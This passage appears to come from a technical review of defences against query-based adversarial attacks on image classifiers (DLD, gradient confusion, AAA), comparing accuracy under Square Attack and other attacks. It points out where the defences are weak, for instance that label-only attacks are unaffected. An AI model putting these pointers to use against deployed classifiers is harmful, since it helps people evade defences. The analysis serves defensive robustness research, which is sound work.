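with the two formulas alternating from band to band. Suppose an attack has reduced the true lead to 4.1, for which DLD returns 4.67. A candidate with a true lead of 4.0 falls in the next band and gets 0.60, so the attack accepts it. A better candidate at 3.5 then gets 0.75, and one at 2.9 gets 3.83, so the attack rejects both. It would accept a worse candidate at 5.0, which gets 0.30.

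Fu and colleagues tested DLD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly, with a budget of 12.75 levels and up to 2,500 queries. They used four versions of Square Attack, three of which handle misleading scores differently from the original. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four versions.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
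| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Image noise, stronger setting | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA, sine version | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| DLD | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

DLD has the best results and does not reduce accuracy on unattacked images, while this amount of noise reduces it by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. But the lowest results for DLD come from a version of Square Attack that is weak even without a defence, leaving the three undefended networks at 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0% accuracy. Most of the accuracy that remains with DLD may therefore be due to the weak attack, and a better-adapted one could lower it considerably.

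The theoretical guarantee also depends on small steps. For a randomised version of DLD, Fu and colleagues prove that an unmodified attack succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

where p is the chance of getting the rising formula, τ the length of a period and ε the most that one step can change the lead. The true lead must be at least τ at the start. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the limit is 1 in 2,048 for ε = 0.5, but 1 in 4 for ε = 2. Crossing a threshold in a tree ensemble can change the score abruptly, so the guarantee may be weak there, although DLD itself needs only the scores and would run on such a model.

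Square Attack compares each candidate with the current best, so the tests cover a simple form of search by ranking, but not search with a population. A misleadingly good score could keep a poor candidate in DFA's pool for many iterations. However, DFA's untargeted score uses only the runner-up's probability, not the top class's lead over it, and Fu and colleagues change only the top class's score. The effect on DFA would therefore depend on whether the service returns raw scores or probabilities, because changing one class's probability shifts all the others.

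### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense also keeps the predicted class, but it uses the network's own gradients to calculate new probabilities for each image. The apparent slope of these probabilities points away from the direction that would help an attacker. In their traces of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent and true directions differed by 25 to 28 degrees on average.

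For very small steps in random directions, an angle of 27 degrees makes the attacker misjudge 27/180, or 15%, of the steps. The guarantee weakens as the steps get larger, so it is weak evidence about Square Attack's large squares or DFA's jumps across many levels. The experiments are better evidence about discrete search. The success rate of BruSLe, which chooses among whole pixels, fell from 79.8% to 38.6%.

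Many of the attacks that still succeeded probably needed little search. Square Attack's successful runs against gradient confusion on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Misleading scores can't stop an attack whose first few random patterns already change the class. DFA also starts with random patterns, so it would probably still succeed in some of the easier cases.

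Gradient confusion did less well on a vision transformer for ImageNet photographs. Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 26.7% against AAA. Javeri and colleagues give a worst case of 30.1% for attacks adapted to the defence, but an attacker can always use the original attack, so the worst case is at least 33.8%. The worst case for AAA was 40.5%, so gradient confusion still does better on that measure.

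Accuracy didn't fall, but the returned probabilities became less informative. On ImageNet, their absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, so about 29% of the total probability moved between classes. This exceeds the set limit of 0.5, possibly because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation. Computing the gradients also adds about 15% to the time per image. The method wouldn't transfer to a tree ensemble, because it relies on gradients and a tree ensemble's gradients are zero.

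Neither DLD nor gradient confusion changes the predicted class, so a label-only attack such as DPAttack would receive the same labels with or without either defence.
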